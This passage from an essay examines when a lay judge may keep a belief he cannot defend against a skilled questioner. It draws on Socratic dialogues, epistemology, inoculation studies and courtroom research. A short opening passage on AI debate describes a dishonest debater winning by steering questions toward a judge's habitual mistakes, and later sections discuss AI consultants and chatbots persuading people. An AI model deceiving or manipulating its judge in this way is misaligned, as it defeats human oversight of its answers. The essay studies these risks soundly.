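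So a prover who truthfully claimed that another number was prime could not win by dividing the possible divisors into ranges. Mathematicians have shorter ways to prove that a number is prime, which she could use instead. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find, and the proof offers no guarantee for those.

The judge also has to get the last small claim right. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues, which found that a dishonest debater could still win if the judge repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. The debater could steer the debate towards questions that the judge tends to get wrong.

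## Should judges keep beliefs they cannot defend?

A judge can reasonably keep a belief he can't defend if the questioner would probably have silenced him even if he were right. He should usually become less sure of it, by a little or a lot, depending on how well he can tell good arguments from bad ones on that subject, how skilled the questioner is, and what other grounds he has for the belief.

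### What a contradiction proves

In Plato's *Charmides*, Charmides suggests that the virtue of sound-mindedness is the same thing as restraint. Socrates gets him to agree that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't, and they conclude that the definition is false. But Charmides could have kept his definition and taken back one of the other two answers. The conversation shows that the three statements can't all be true, but not which one is false.

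The philosopher Gregory Vlastos named this "the problem of the elenchus" in a 1983 paper. According to *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the debate that followed, Vlastos asked how Socrates could claim to have proved a thesis false when he had shown only that it conflicts with premises that nobody has given a reason for. Socrates does sometimes claim this, as in the *Gorgias*, when he asks whether he has not proved his own view true and Polus says that he clearly has.

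Vlastos's solution was that Socrates makes two assumptions. The first is that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. The second is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent. If one of them were false, by the first assumption he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, and his beliefs would be inconsistent. So all his moral beliefs must be true, including those he uses as premises. Vlastos thought Socrates based both assumptions on experience, since the people he questioned kept contradicting themselves and he did not.

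Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected that experience could not have taught Socrates the first assumption. Questioning people showed him that their beliefs conflicted, but not which of them were true. They also noticed that a false moral belief might conflict only with a nonmoral belief, so Socrates' moral beliefs could be consistent and still include a false one.

Richard Kraut doubted there was a problem to solve. He pointed out that every argument begins from premises nobody has argued for, and that Socrates may simply have found his premises compelling. Vlastos then conceded that the first assumption appears only in the *Gorgias*. He now thought that in the earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable that he expects people to give up their thesis before the premises, and they always do.

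A lay judge would probably do the same, and so can lose a correct belief. Vlastos's first assumption would not prevent this, even if it held for every subject. On that assumption, anyone with a false belief also has true beliefs that contradict it, but someone with a true belief may also have false ones that contradict it. The man who knew that switching doors wins two times in three also accepted that two possibilities are equally likely when he can see nothing favouring either. He gave up the true belief because the questioner started from the false one, though a questioner could have used the true belief to refute the false one. Reich (1998) argues similarly in *Confusion about the Socratic Method* that Callicles, another of Socrates' opponents in the *Gorgias*, could have kept his first thesis by revising a later answer.

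One reason other scholars have suggested for trusting the premises more than the thesis is that both people accept the premises, whereas only the answerer accepts the thesis. But if the questioner is only pretending to accept a premise, his agreement is no evidence for it. In the three-doors example, both men may sincerely accept the premise, and it still misleads them.

Hugh Benson claims less for the elenchus. He thinks Socrates wants to show that people lack the knowledge they claim to have, because someone who knows a subject would not contradict himself about it. A judge who contradicts himself can accept that he doesn't fully understand the subject, though he may still have the right answer.

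### Being surer of the belief than of the argument

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a famous reply to arguments that seem to refute something obvious. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain about ordinary physical objects. Moore answered that he was more certain that he knew there was a pencil in front of him than he was of Russell's assumptions. He suspected that a particular assumption was false, but his reply did not depend on identifying it.

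Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when a person may resist an argument that looks flawless to him, and when resisting is dogmatism. He defends the view that when a general principle conflicts with our judgement about a particular case, we should keep the judgement and give up the principle.

This helps the man at the three doors. The questioner relies on a general principle about equally likely possibilities, while the man remembers particular games. Suppose he watched his friend play 300 rounds, switching every time, and win 200. If switching made no difference, the chance of winning that many would be less than one in a hundred million. He has far better reason to believe that switching helps than that he understood every question in the sense the questioner's argument requires.

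Being surer of a belief does not mean that the argument should have no effect on it. Imagine a judge who is 90% sure of something. Considered separately, the questioner's premises seem 80% likely to be all true. Then he realises that they rule out his belief. If his evidence for the belief has nothing to do with his evidence for the premises, he can work out what to think from the four possible combinations:

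| Belief | Premises | Probability before he sees the conflict | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | All true | 72% | 0% |
| True | At least one false | 18% | 64% |
| False | All true | 8% | 29% |
| False | At least one false | 2% | 7% |

Like Moore, he is still more confident in his belief than in the premises, but his confidence in it has fallen from 90% to 64%. If he had started at 99%, it would have fallen only to about 95%. Moore's reply therefore works much better for the belief that there is a pencil in front of one's eyes than for the beliefs about drugs, policies or distant events that lay judges are often asked to defend.

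Susanna Rinard argues in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that even common sense is not immune to philosophical argument. Most people agree that science can overturn it, as when astronomers showed that the earth moves. But scientific arguments also rely on philosophical assumptions, for example about which theory the evidence supports best. If the astronomers were right to trust those assumptions more than common sense, a purely philosophical argument could start from assumptions that are just as credible. So a judge has to weigh his belief against the argument's actual premises, and can't decide beforehand that no argument could be strong enough to overturn it.

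### Knowing that an argument misleads

Sometimes people know that an argument has gone wrong without knowing where. For example, let *x* be 1. Then *x*² equals *x*, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives *x*² − 1 = *x* − 1. The left side is (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), so dividing both sides by *x* − 1 leaves *x* + 1 = 1. Then *x* is 0, so 1 equals 0. The mistake is dividing by *x* − 1, which is zero, but someone who doesn't notice this still knows that 1 is not 0.

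Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that the same can be true of controversial questions in politics, religion and science. He opposes John Stuart Mill, who held that a person who can't refute the other side's reasons should suspend judgement. Fantl asks us to imagine a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, but he still knows he did it.

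The murderer has an advantage, because he remembers something that nobody else saw. Fantl therefore considers arguments that would convince many people even if they had all the believer's evidence. He says believers can sometimes still know that they are right after hearing such an argument. Somebody could easily construct a seemingly flawless argument against any controversial truth, so coming across one is weak evidence against that truth.

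Failure to find a fault in an argument is weakest as evidence that the argument is sound when it uses methods the listener can't evaluate. Someone who has never studied statistics should expect to find no fault in a misleading statistical argument, because he wouldn't recognise the fault if he saw it. But this justifies keeping his own belief only if that belief rests on something he can judge. A woman who has driven her green car for ten years needn't doubt its colour because an expert in optics shows her an equation she can't follow. A witness who saw a passing car for two seconds under street lamps should take the equation more seriously, since it may show that the lamps made a blue car look green.

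This gives amateurs a surprising advantage. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep one's knowledge while dismissing arguments against it. Fantl replies in *Precis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies* that amateurs can be more immune than experts to misleading arguments in some ways and some situations. It seems odd that a patient could weaken her position by taking a course in statistics, but the course would also help her find real mistakes in arguments against her belief, and finding one should make her surer of that belief than an amateur could reasonably be.

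### When true and false arguments sound alike

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being in the amateur's position. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory that planets had nearly collided with the earth. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously right. The same thing happened when he read the replies to the rebuttals, and it continued for several more rounds.

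Alexander stopped being persuaded when he read other eccentric historians. Several were almost as persuasive, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the earth's orbit. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019) gives the principle behind this decision. If a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then sounding convincing is not evidence that an argument is true, and one should keep the opinion one had before.

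The two usually don't sound exactly alike, so the judge needs to know how much they differ. Suppose 1,000 judges are each 90% sure of something, and 900 of them are right. A skilled questioner leaves 90 of the 100 who are wrong without a reply. The table shows how sure a judge should be after running out of replies, depending on how often judges who are right also run out.

| Right judges who run out of replies | Number right, with no reply | Number wrong, with no reply | Chance that a judge with no reply is right |
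|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| 80% | 720 | 90 | 89% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In the first row, the questioner silences judges equally often whether they are right or wrong, as in Alexander's principle, so a judge with no reply should stay 90% sure of his belief. In the second, his confidence should fall only to about 89%. In the third, judges who are right nearly always have an answer, so lacking one is evidence of being wrong, and his confidence should fall to about 50%.

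The same calculation works for any starting confidence if the judge thinks in odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of having no reply if right ÷ chance of having no reply if wrong).

A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 80/90 gives 8 to 1, or 89%, and multiplying them by 10/90 gives 1 to 1, or 50%.

By the same reasoning, finding a reply should raise a judge's confidence. In the second row, 180 right judges and 10 wrong ones have a reply, so a judge who has one should become about 95% sure. In the third row, he should become about 99% sure. In the first row, though, he should stay at 90%, so someone who follows Alexander's principle shouldn't become more confident after winning an argument either.

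### What the experiments imply

Experiments rarely record whether people run out of replies, but some record how often they change their answers, and the same formula applies. In the COVID-19 study, a lone AI consultant changed the minds of 51% of the judges who started with a right answer and 75% of those who started with a wrong one. If a judge was 90% sure of his first answer and notices that such a consultant has talked him out of it, his confidence in that answer should therefore fall only to about 86%, so he would have good reason to go back to it.

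In the bat-and-ball and marriage puzzles, by contrast, people gave up only about 1% of their right answers after reading an opposing argument, but 43% of their wrong ones. If someone was 90% sure of an answer and found the argument against it convincing, their confidence should fall to about 17%. This figure is rough because only one person gave up a right answer. But even if people gave up 5% of their right answers, that confidence should still fall to 51%.

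So feeling persuaded is strong evidence on a puzzle that people can check for themselves, but weak evidence about masks and aerosols when they hear only one side. These rates also come from particular people and arguments. A specialist in aerosols would presumably give up fewer right answers than the judges in the COVID-19 study did, so she should give more weight to being persuaded by a consultant.

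### Refusing to listen

A judge can avoid being talked out of a belief by never hearing the questioner. Millar's *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* discusses a 2006 argument by the philosopher Neil Levy that lay people often end up worse off when they examine controversial questions for themselves. For example, a man might know little about climate science except that nearly all climate scientists think human activity is warming the planet. If he reads an article claiming that the science isn't settled, he won't notice all of its mistakes and will probably come to believe some of them.

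Levy concludes that people should avoid material that conflicts with what they already believe. Millar points out that, by this rule, someone who denies climate change should avoid the reports of the United Nations' climate panel. Millar's own rule applies only to scientific questions on which experts clearly agree. On those questions, lay people should avoid material that rejects the consensus, whatever they believed before, though experts may read it.

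Millar supports this with psychological research showing that people tend to accept claims they can't check. In one experiment, people who read a statement three times over two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that the source was unreliable. In another, people had a more accurate idea of the consensus after reading that 97% of climate scientists agree, but the improvement disappeared when they then read that there is no consensus.

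Millar also argues that corrections do not fully repair the damage, and cites a study in which their benefits disappeared within three days. This may be too pessimistic. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a second conversation undid the damage, though the researchers measured this only immediately afterwards.

Millar answers the charge of dogmatism by arguing that an open-minded person owes someone a hearing only if listening has a reasonable chance of bringing her closer to the truth. A lay person who avoids the article is being humble about his abilities, since he would be overconfident to think he could read it safely. He can find out what scientists agree on without judging the science himself, by looking for review articles, surveys of researchers and statements by scientific academies. Even if he mistakes a few impostors for experts, they will be a small minority of those he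 counts.

This also gives the man with the climate article a good answer to a questioner who shows that he can't explain how carbon dioxide traps heat. He believed in climate change because the experts agree, not because he could explain it, and the questions have not challenged the experts' agreement.

Many lay judges can't use Millar's rule. A juror has to hear both sides, and no scientific academy takes a position on the facts of a case, such as whether the car was green. Even in medicine, experts may agree about what a drug does on average but disagree about whether a particular patient should take it.

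### The dogmatism paradox

These arguments for keeping a belief can also seem to justify ignoring all evidence against it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke presented this problem as a paradox, which Gilbert Harman discussed in print in 1973. Suppose the witness knows that the car was green. Any evidence that it was blue is then misleading, because it supports something false. She can work this out before she has seen any such evidence. Since nobody should let misleading evidence change their mind, she can decide now to ignore any evidence counsel may produce that the car was blue.

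If counsel produces a traffic-camera photograph that shows a blue car, a witness who knows the car was green should not simply ignore it, even though she may know beforehand that any such photograph would mislead. Harman's solution was that knowledge can disappear when new evidence arrives. Once she has seen the photograph, she may no longer know that the car was green, and then she no longer has her reason for ignoring it.

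Fantl accepts what he calls the "unpalatable dogmatist conclusion" only for cases where someone hears an argument and still knows that its conclusion is false. He thinks that person should disregard the argument. He agrees with Harman that some arguments and evidence destroy knowledge, so he is not telling the witness to ignore the photograph.

The odds formula shows why she should treat the photograph differently from a clever argument. Suppose the camera makes 95% of blue cars and 2% of green cars look blue. If she began 90% sure that the car was green, a photograph of a blue-looking car should lower her confidence to about 16%. Being silenced by a questioner who silences 90% of mistaken witnesses and 80% of correct ones should lower it only from 90% to about 89%.

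She should not ignore that one point, however. If ten such questioners each gave her a different argument, and each left her without a reply, her confidence should fall to about 73%. After 19 it should be below 50%. A witness who dismissed every argument because it was weak evidence by itself would still be 90% sure after the nineteenth. (If all 19 had used the same argument, she should count it roughly once.)

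### The same defence for people who are wrong

A man who wrongly thinks that switching doors makes no difference can defend himself in the same way. When someone shows him the correct calculation, he can say that he is surer of his belief than of the premises, or that a clever person can make anything sound convincing.

Fantl can reply that this man doesn't know that switching makes no difference, because switching does make a difference, so the permission to ignore arguments doesn't apply to him. That is correct, but it doesn't help the man. He thinks he knows, just as the other man does, so both would conclude that the permission applies to them.

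*Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* (2020) gives a reason to distrust this feeling. It treats open-mindedness as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. On this view, the risk of losing a true belief does not make open-mindedness a fault, because people are already too inclined to keep their beliefs. If so, a judge who estimates how much an argument should change his mind will probably estimate too low.

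He can also ask whether his grounds would look the same if he were wrong. If the man who watched 300 rounds were wrong, he would have seen about 150 wins instead of 200, so his memory supports his belief. The mistaken man has only the feeling that two closed doors must be equally likely to hide the car. This puzzle is famous because most people have that feeling and it is wrong. Fantl allows that such a feeling can sometimes amount to knowledge, because it may reflect a lifetime of experience, but few people have long experience of hosts who know where the car is.

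A belief taken from someone else is harder to test. A patient who trusts her doctor can't easily say what she would have noticed if his advice were bad. He may have treated her well for years, which is some evidence that his advice is good, but a pleasant doctor with outdated views might have done the same.

### Plato's warning against hating argument

Someone who keeps a correct belief they cannot defend may stop trusting reasoning as a result. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates spends his last day arguing that the soul is immortal. His friends find his arguments convincing until Simmias and Cebes raise objections. Phaedo, who tells the story, says that the listeners then began to doubt the earlier arguments and any that might come later, and wondered whether they were fit to judge at all.

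Before he answers the objections, Socrates warns his listeners not to become haters of argument. He compares this to coming to hate people. Someone who knows little about human nature trusts a friend completely, then finds out that the friend is dishonest. After this happens several times, he decides that nobody is any good. If he had known people better, he would have realised that very good and very bad people are both rare, and that most are somewhere in between.

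In the same way, Socrates says, someone unskilled in argument believes an argument, then decides it is false, and then does the same with another. In the end he thinks that no argument is reliable, and that he is wise for having noticed. Socrates thinks it would be pitiful if such a person blamed arguments for his own lack of skill, and so missed the truth when a sound argument was available.

Alexander's experience with Velikovsky was very similar, but he drew a narrower conclusion. He blamed his own judgement, as Socrates recommends, but only in fields where he knows little and many arguments are deceptive. Socrates also wanted his friends to become better at arguing, but Alexander, like most people, had no wish to spend thirty years studying the ancient Near East.

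He admits that his attitude has a drawback. If someone showed him a correct new theory about the early Bronze Age, he would agree that it sounded convincing but refuse to change his mind. He thinks that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to fall for nonsense, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. A lay judge who defers to archaeologists therefore relies on some archaeologists to take such arguments seriously.

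### Judging the questioner

To use the odds formula, a judge has to estimate how often this questioner would silence him if he were right. He can sometimes test this by asking the questioner to argue against something he can check. If he has no answer but then finds that he was right, he has learned that his silence is weak evidence that he is wrong. He could also ask for the best case on the other side. If that case is just as hard to answer, the first one should hardly have changed his mind.

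A judge can use Alexander's method without the questioner's cooperation. If he has been unable to rebut any of five theories that contradict one another, he has failed to rebut at least four false ones, and he should expect to be equally unable to rebut the next false one. He can also learn from a series of questions with known answers, as the people in the quiz seem to have done, but a juror usually never finds out which answers were right.

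The questioner's motive matters because it affects which beliefs he attacks. Suppose a patient's friend is a pharmacist who gains nothing by disagreeing with her. He questions about half of her false beliefs and one in twenty of her true ones. If he questions a belief she is 90% sure of, her confidence should fall to about 47% even before he gives a reason. But if a lawyer attacks every witness for the other side, the jury learns nothing about a particular witness from the mere fact that the lawyer attacked him.

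A questioner's motives don't determine whether he is right. A surgeon may earn more by operating, for example, and still have a patient who needs the operation. So a judge who discovers a questioner's motive can't treat it as a refutation, but he can stop treating the challenge itself as a sign that he has made a mistake.

A judge often won't know what kind of questioner he is facing. Suppose he is 90% confident in his belief and thinks the questioner is equally likely to be one who silences 80% of people who are right or one who silences only 10% of them. Both kinds silence 90% of people who are wrong. If he runs out of replies, his confidence should fall to about 82%. That is closer to the 89% he would keep if he knew he faced the first kind than to the 50% he would keep with the second, because losing the argument is a sign that he has met the first kind.

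This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a judge who dislikes a conclusion can always tell himself that the questioner was unusually skilled. To be fair, he has to make the same allowance for skilled questioners who agree with him. If he thinks opposing counsel could have made any witness look unreliable, he should also discount a brilliant cross-examination of a witness he already distrusted.

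## What else protects judges from being led astray?

It is harder to question people out of a correct belief if they have already seen the objections answered, if they know what to expect from a questioner, or if someone stops the questioner from confusing them. But most of these protections could also help people keep false beliefs. Explaining to jurors how witnesses go wrong and checking a doubtful step independently may be exceptions.

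A protection that only makes people stubborn can do harm. Suppose again that questioning leads judges to abandon 20% of their right answers and correct 50% of their wrong ones. A group that starts out 90% right ends up 77% right. If something makes these judges half as likely to change any answer, right or wrong, they end up 83.5% right instead. But a group that starts out 50% right would end up 65% right without this stubbornness and only 57.5% right with it.

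### Knowing why a belief is true

In the *Meno*, Socrates says that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa guides travellers as well as a man who knows the way. But he says true opinions don't stay, like the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. Working out why an opinion is true ties it down and turns it into knowledge.

Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates says that the slave boy's new opinions about the square are like a dream, and that the boy will come to know the subject if people ask him the same questions often and in different ways. Consistent with this, almost half of the modern students who agreed to every step of the same lesson couldn't double another square a few minutes later.

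In the *Republic*, repeated questioning has the opposite effect. Socrates describes a young man who has grown up with sound convictions about what is just and honourable. Someone asks him what "honourable" means and refutes each answer he gives, until he no longer sees any difference between honourable and shameful. Socrates compares young people new to argument to puppies that love to tear at everyone near them. They refute others and are refuted in turn, and soon believe nothing they believed before. In his ideal city, therefore, nobody trains in philosophical argument before thirty.

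The questions in the *Meno* lead the boy back to the reason for his answer, while those in the *Republic* only refute answers, which may be why Plato expects such different results. Making people wait until thirty to study dialectic protects bad convictions as well as good ones, but Plato can accept that because he assumes the city has taught its children the truth.

Understanding is a more selective protection, because someone who knows why a belief is true can tell whether an objection affects that reason. If the boy can count the four halves of the tilted square, he has no reason to be swayed by the staircase, and he would still notice if someone showed him that he had miscounted. The puzzle experiments support this, since people who could justify their right answers almost never gave them up. But people often think they understand more than they do, and a wrong explanation can make them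 hold a false belief just as firmly. Jurors also don't have time to become experts on street lighting.

### Practice with weak objections

The American psychologist William McGuire thought that shielding people from refutation, as Plato wanted to do with the young, made their beliefs fragile. He reasoned that people avoid arguments against what they believe, so they become confident without learning to defend their beliefs, much as someone raised without germs looks healthy but has no immunity. He proposed inoculating people by showing them weakened attacks on a belief, along with replies, so that they resist stronger attacks later. The attacks warn them that the belief is vulnerable, and the replies show them how to defend it.

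In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that nearly all their students held and had probably never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The students read or wrote defences of some of these beliefs, and two days later read attacks on them. According to *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength* (Foster, 1968), about half of the students who had to write without an outline produced one argument or none.

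Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, reports belief scores on a scale where 15 means complete agreement. Beliefs that nobody attacked averaged 12.62. An attack without an earlier defence brought them down to 6.64, slightly on the false side of "uncertain". Reading or writing supporting arguments beforehand hardly helped, and belief still fell to 7.39. Students who had dealt with refuted objections stayed just over 10, in the range for "probably true".

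In that experiment, the attack used the same objections that the students had seen refuted, but a real questioner may use others. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) compared the two situations with 168 students, who read both the defence and the attack in one session. The table shows average belief after the attack; without any attack, the average was 12.44.

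| What students read before the attack | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used other objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Reading objections to a belief along with their refutations protected it almost completely against the same objections, but not at all against new ones. Reading supporting arguments alone did little. However, students who read both lost about half as much belief to new objections as students who read nothing.

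McGuire suspected that students who had learned that a belief was vulnerable needed time to think of further arguments for it. This would explain another experiment that Vinson describes, in which a week passed between defence and attack. Belief fell to 5.73 without a defence, but only to 8.70 among students who had seen replies to objections other than those used in the attack. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a proposal for teaching people about AI, cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) as confirming that inoculation also helps against objections that nobody has refuted in advance.

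A man who believes in switching doors could prepare in this way by hearing the argument that two closed doors must be equally likely to hide the car, and the reply that the host knew where it was. He would then recognise the four questions when asked them. He might do less well against an unfamiliar argument, such as one about whether a contestant's first choice can affect the car, unless he also understood why switching works.

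McGuire found that replies worked about as well after an attack as before it. So a reply may still help a judge who has just lost an argument, though in this experiment it came in the same session as the attack.

### How large is the effect?

McGuire and Papageorgis published too few statistics for anyone to calculate exactly how well inoculation worked. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, therefore repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using one of the original beliefs, that antibiotics have greatly benefited mankind, and a new one, that investing in education is important. The students read the attack two to seven days after the defence. Belief fell by an average of 1.40 points among those who had read refuted objections, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read neither.

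These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of inoculation. Before the attack, students who had read refuted objections believed a little less strongly than students who had read nothing (12.91 compared with 13.13), although this difference could be due to chance. After the attack, they scored only 0.6 points higher than the students who had read nothing, on a 15-point scale. The researchers also excluded 188 students who scored below 10 on either belief before the attack, and the refuted objections could have caused some of those students' doubts.

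The result also varied by topic. Inoculation clearly worked better than no defence for the belief about education, but not for the one about antibiotics. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the attack and defence on antibiotics, which came from the original experiment, may have seemed out of date.

The 2010 meta-analysis found that inoculation had an average advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations over no defence, so the average inoculated person held on to the belief better than about two thirds of people who had no preparation. Its advantage over supporting arguments was about half as large. Only about half of the studies made this second comparison, and they included none of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics.

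### It works for false beliefs too

All of this works whether or not the belief is true. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda, without necessarily caring what the evidence showed. One belief he defended was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this, so if the inoculation had lasted, it would have helped his students resist good medical advice.

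Inoculation may even discourage people from considering new objections fairly. In the experiment with a week's delay, students rated the attack's credibility out of 70. Those with no defence gave it about 54, and those who had seen its objections refuted gave it about 45. Students who had seen only other objections refuted gave a similarly low rating, although they had been shown no flaw in the attack's arguments.

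McGuire also warned against assuming that the results would hold for controversial beliefs or for attacks by an authority who is physically present. A lay judge may face both at once. The students he tested read the attack on paper and answered no questions about it, so they hadn't made any admissions they would have to take back.

A small experiment by Foster suggests that objections are harder to resist when people have to come up with them themselves. Psychology students spent five minutes writing arguments against statements that many of them strongly believed, without any replies. Some then moved towards the position they had just argued for, and more had done so a week later. Every student wrote objections, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway. Still, anyone who tries to protect a belief by imagining the case against it should probably look for replies too.

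### Warnings about chatbots

A general warning takes less effort than preparing a reply to every objection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies in which some participants were warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they can be instructed to persuade. Participants in the second study talked to xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers conclude that the warning helps protect people.

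However, the model nearly always argued against the participant's existing opinion. (For people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose its side at random.) "Protection" therefore meant keeping one's first opinion, and political opinions often have no agreed right answer. To find out whether the warning helps people keep true beliefs in particular, researchers would have to test it with a model that sometimes argues for the truth.

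Liu and colleagues' quiz comes closer, because Claude sometimes argued for the right answer. Participants learned to resist Claude's wrong answers without reliably rejecting more of its right ones. However, they learned this from experience rather than from a detailed warning.

The content of a warning may matter. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, it made little difference. You can't tell whether someone is wrong just from knowing that he wants to persuade you, but if you know that he may leave things out, you can look for what is missing.

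Even so, people may spot a trick and still fall for it. Fransen and colleagues make this point about training people to recognise manipulation. Researchers often test such training by asking how reliable a message seems rather than whether it changed anyone's beliefs. In the debates about detective stories, participants who said they knew a rhetorical device were no better at resisting it.

### Explaining instead of warning

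Judges in court also warn juries through instructions called directions. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, tested two kinds of direction on 411 British adults. They read a short murder case loosely based on the case of Sam Hallam, who was convicted in England in 2005 and cleared by the Court of Appeal in 2012. The evidence came almost entirely from two eyewitnesses.

In the strong version of the case, both witnesses named the defendant at once and independently. In the weak version, one witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who read the weak version would have acquitted.

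Some participants first read a short direction that an honest and convincing witness can be mistaken. Others read a longer one explaining how false memories form, with examples from research. For instance, a witness may recognise someone's face from another occasion and mistake that person for the culprit.

The longer direction reduced convictions from 41.2% to 23.5% when the evidence was weak. When the evidence was strong, 73.3% convicted after reading the longer direction and 72.1% without any direction. The short direction made people slightly less sure that the defendant was responsible, but did not reliably change their verdicts.

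This experiment provides better evidence than most of the others because it tests whether people still accept strong evidence. A direction that only made jurors suspicious would have reduced convictions in both versions. Helm cites American research in which jury instructions made people dismissive of eyewitnesses in general. Her own result is less secure than the four percentages suggest, because the difference between the direction's effects on weak and strong evidence was not statistically significant by the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.096; researchers normally require less than 0.05). Her participants also read a summary alone, without the discussion a real jury would have.

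The longer direction may have worked because it told people when to doubt a witness. Someone who knows how a familiar face can mislead can ask whether this witness had seen the defendant somewhere else, rather than having to doubt all witnesses or none. Helm also thinks directions should come before the evidence, because jurors fit what they hear into a story as the trial goes on and may ignore a later warning that doesn't suit it.

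Nobody in Helm's experiment heard a cross-examination, but a judge could give jurors a similar explanation of one. The judge could say that counsel may ask whether a witness had been drinking without any reason to think so, and give an example of a sober witness who seemed unreliable because of such questions. The interviews with outgoing and shy questions suggest that this could help jurors disregard the question itself. It might help less with true answers that counsel chose to draw out, since listeners who knew that the interviewer had chosen the questions at random still judged the woman by her answers.

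### Preparing the witness

Witnesses can also learn about counsel's methods. Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012), in *Evidence in Court*, had 60 people watch a crime and then face a practising barrister in a mock courtroom. The barrister asked half of them complicated questions and the other half simpler versions of the same questions. Half of the witnesses had received a booklet about cross-examination, and they gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the others.

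If the booklet had only made witnesses cautious, they would probably have made fewer errors but also given fewer correct answers. Wheatcroft and Ellison think that it helped witnesses process the questions, and that written advice about misleading tactics could partly protect them. Much of the harm from negative questions seems to come from confusion, so it makes sense that knowing about such questions would help.

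The booklet described what would happen in court. Rehearsing answers is riskier, because mistaken witnesses can rehearse too and may become more confident, as they did in the 1981 experiment by Wells and colleagues.

### Someone to interrupt the questioner

Children may need help during the questioning itself. England and Wales provide Registered Intermediaries, trained professionals who help vulnerable witnesses and lawyers understand one another. *Intermediaries and cross examination resilience in children* tested their effect. Children watched two men give a talk about Victorian schools, during which one stole the other's phone or keys. About 11 months later, experienced barristers cross-examined 176 of the children over a video link. Each barrister had a defence statement with seven false claims and could challenge a child up to four times on each claim.

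The cross-examinations averaged less than nine minutes, but 94% of the children agreed with at least one of the seven false claims. Only ten children resisted all seven, and five agreed with all of them.

Intermediaries helped 33 of the children. Before the questioning, they assessed how well each child communicated, and practised with each child saying "I don't know" and telling an adult he was wrong. They advised the barristers to use short questions with one point each, and to avoid endings such as "didn't he?". They interrupted when a barrister forgot this advice or a child seemed lost. They objected only to how a barrister asked, not to what he wanted to suggest.

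The researchers scored each answer 0 if the child gave in at once, 1 if they gave in after a further challenge, and 2 if they never gave in. After they allowed for age, intelligence and memory, children with an intermediary scored 0.63 points higher than children who had a standard interview and no intermediary (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.88). But the intermediaries had also helped these children in their first interview, prepared them and changed the barristers' questions, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

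The score also counted only false claims, so a child who had learned to always contradict barristers would have received full marks, even if they would also have rejected a true correction. That seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the intermediaries told the children that they could also say when the barrister was right. But only a test that also scored responses to true suggestions could settle this.

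### Putting the answer on record

All 176 children had two further protections. They listened to a recording of their own first interview before the questioning, and an adult told them that they could say "I don't know" and correct the barrister. This clearly wasn't enough, since nearly all of them still gave in at least once. We don't know how much worse they would have done without the protections, because every child had both.

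There is some old evidence that commitment helps adults. Vinson summarises a 1955 study in which people who made a private decision kept to their intention longer than people who weren't invited to decide, and a 1956 study in which stating an opinion publicly made it firmer still. Commitment could offset one of the questioner's advantages, which is that Socrates' answerers feel bound by each premise they grant. Someone who has already written down his belief is bound by that too.

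However, commitment to a belief depends little on whether the belief is true. In a 1959 experiment, people clung more firmly to a belief after merely hearing that someone else thought they held it. A judge who writes down a wrong answer will presumably defend it too.

Writing down the reasons should be more useful than writing down the answer alone. For example, a patient may trust her doctor but defend his advice with a half-remembered fact about the drug. If she wrote "he has treated me well for years" before anyone questioned her, she can see afterwards that the questioner refuted the fact but not her real reason. And if the questioner shows that the doctor's information is twenty years old, she can see from the same note that she should reconsider.

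A judge also has to say "I don't know" at the right point in the argument. The man at the three doors could say it when the questioner asks whether two possibilities are equally likely whenever nothing favours either. That would stop the argument, and he would keep his belief about switching. If he says it only at the end, when asked whether switching helps, he has given up the belief. But someone who answers "I don't know" to every premise can never learn that he is wrong, and will soon seem obstructive, as Aristotle's answerers feared they would.

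### Going back over the argument

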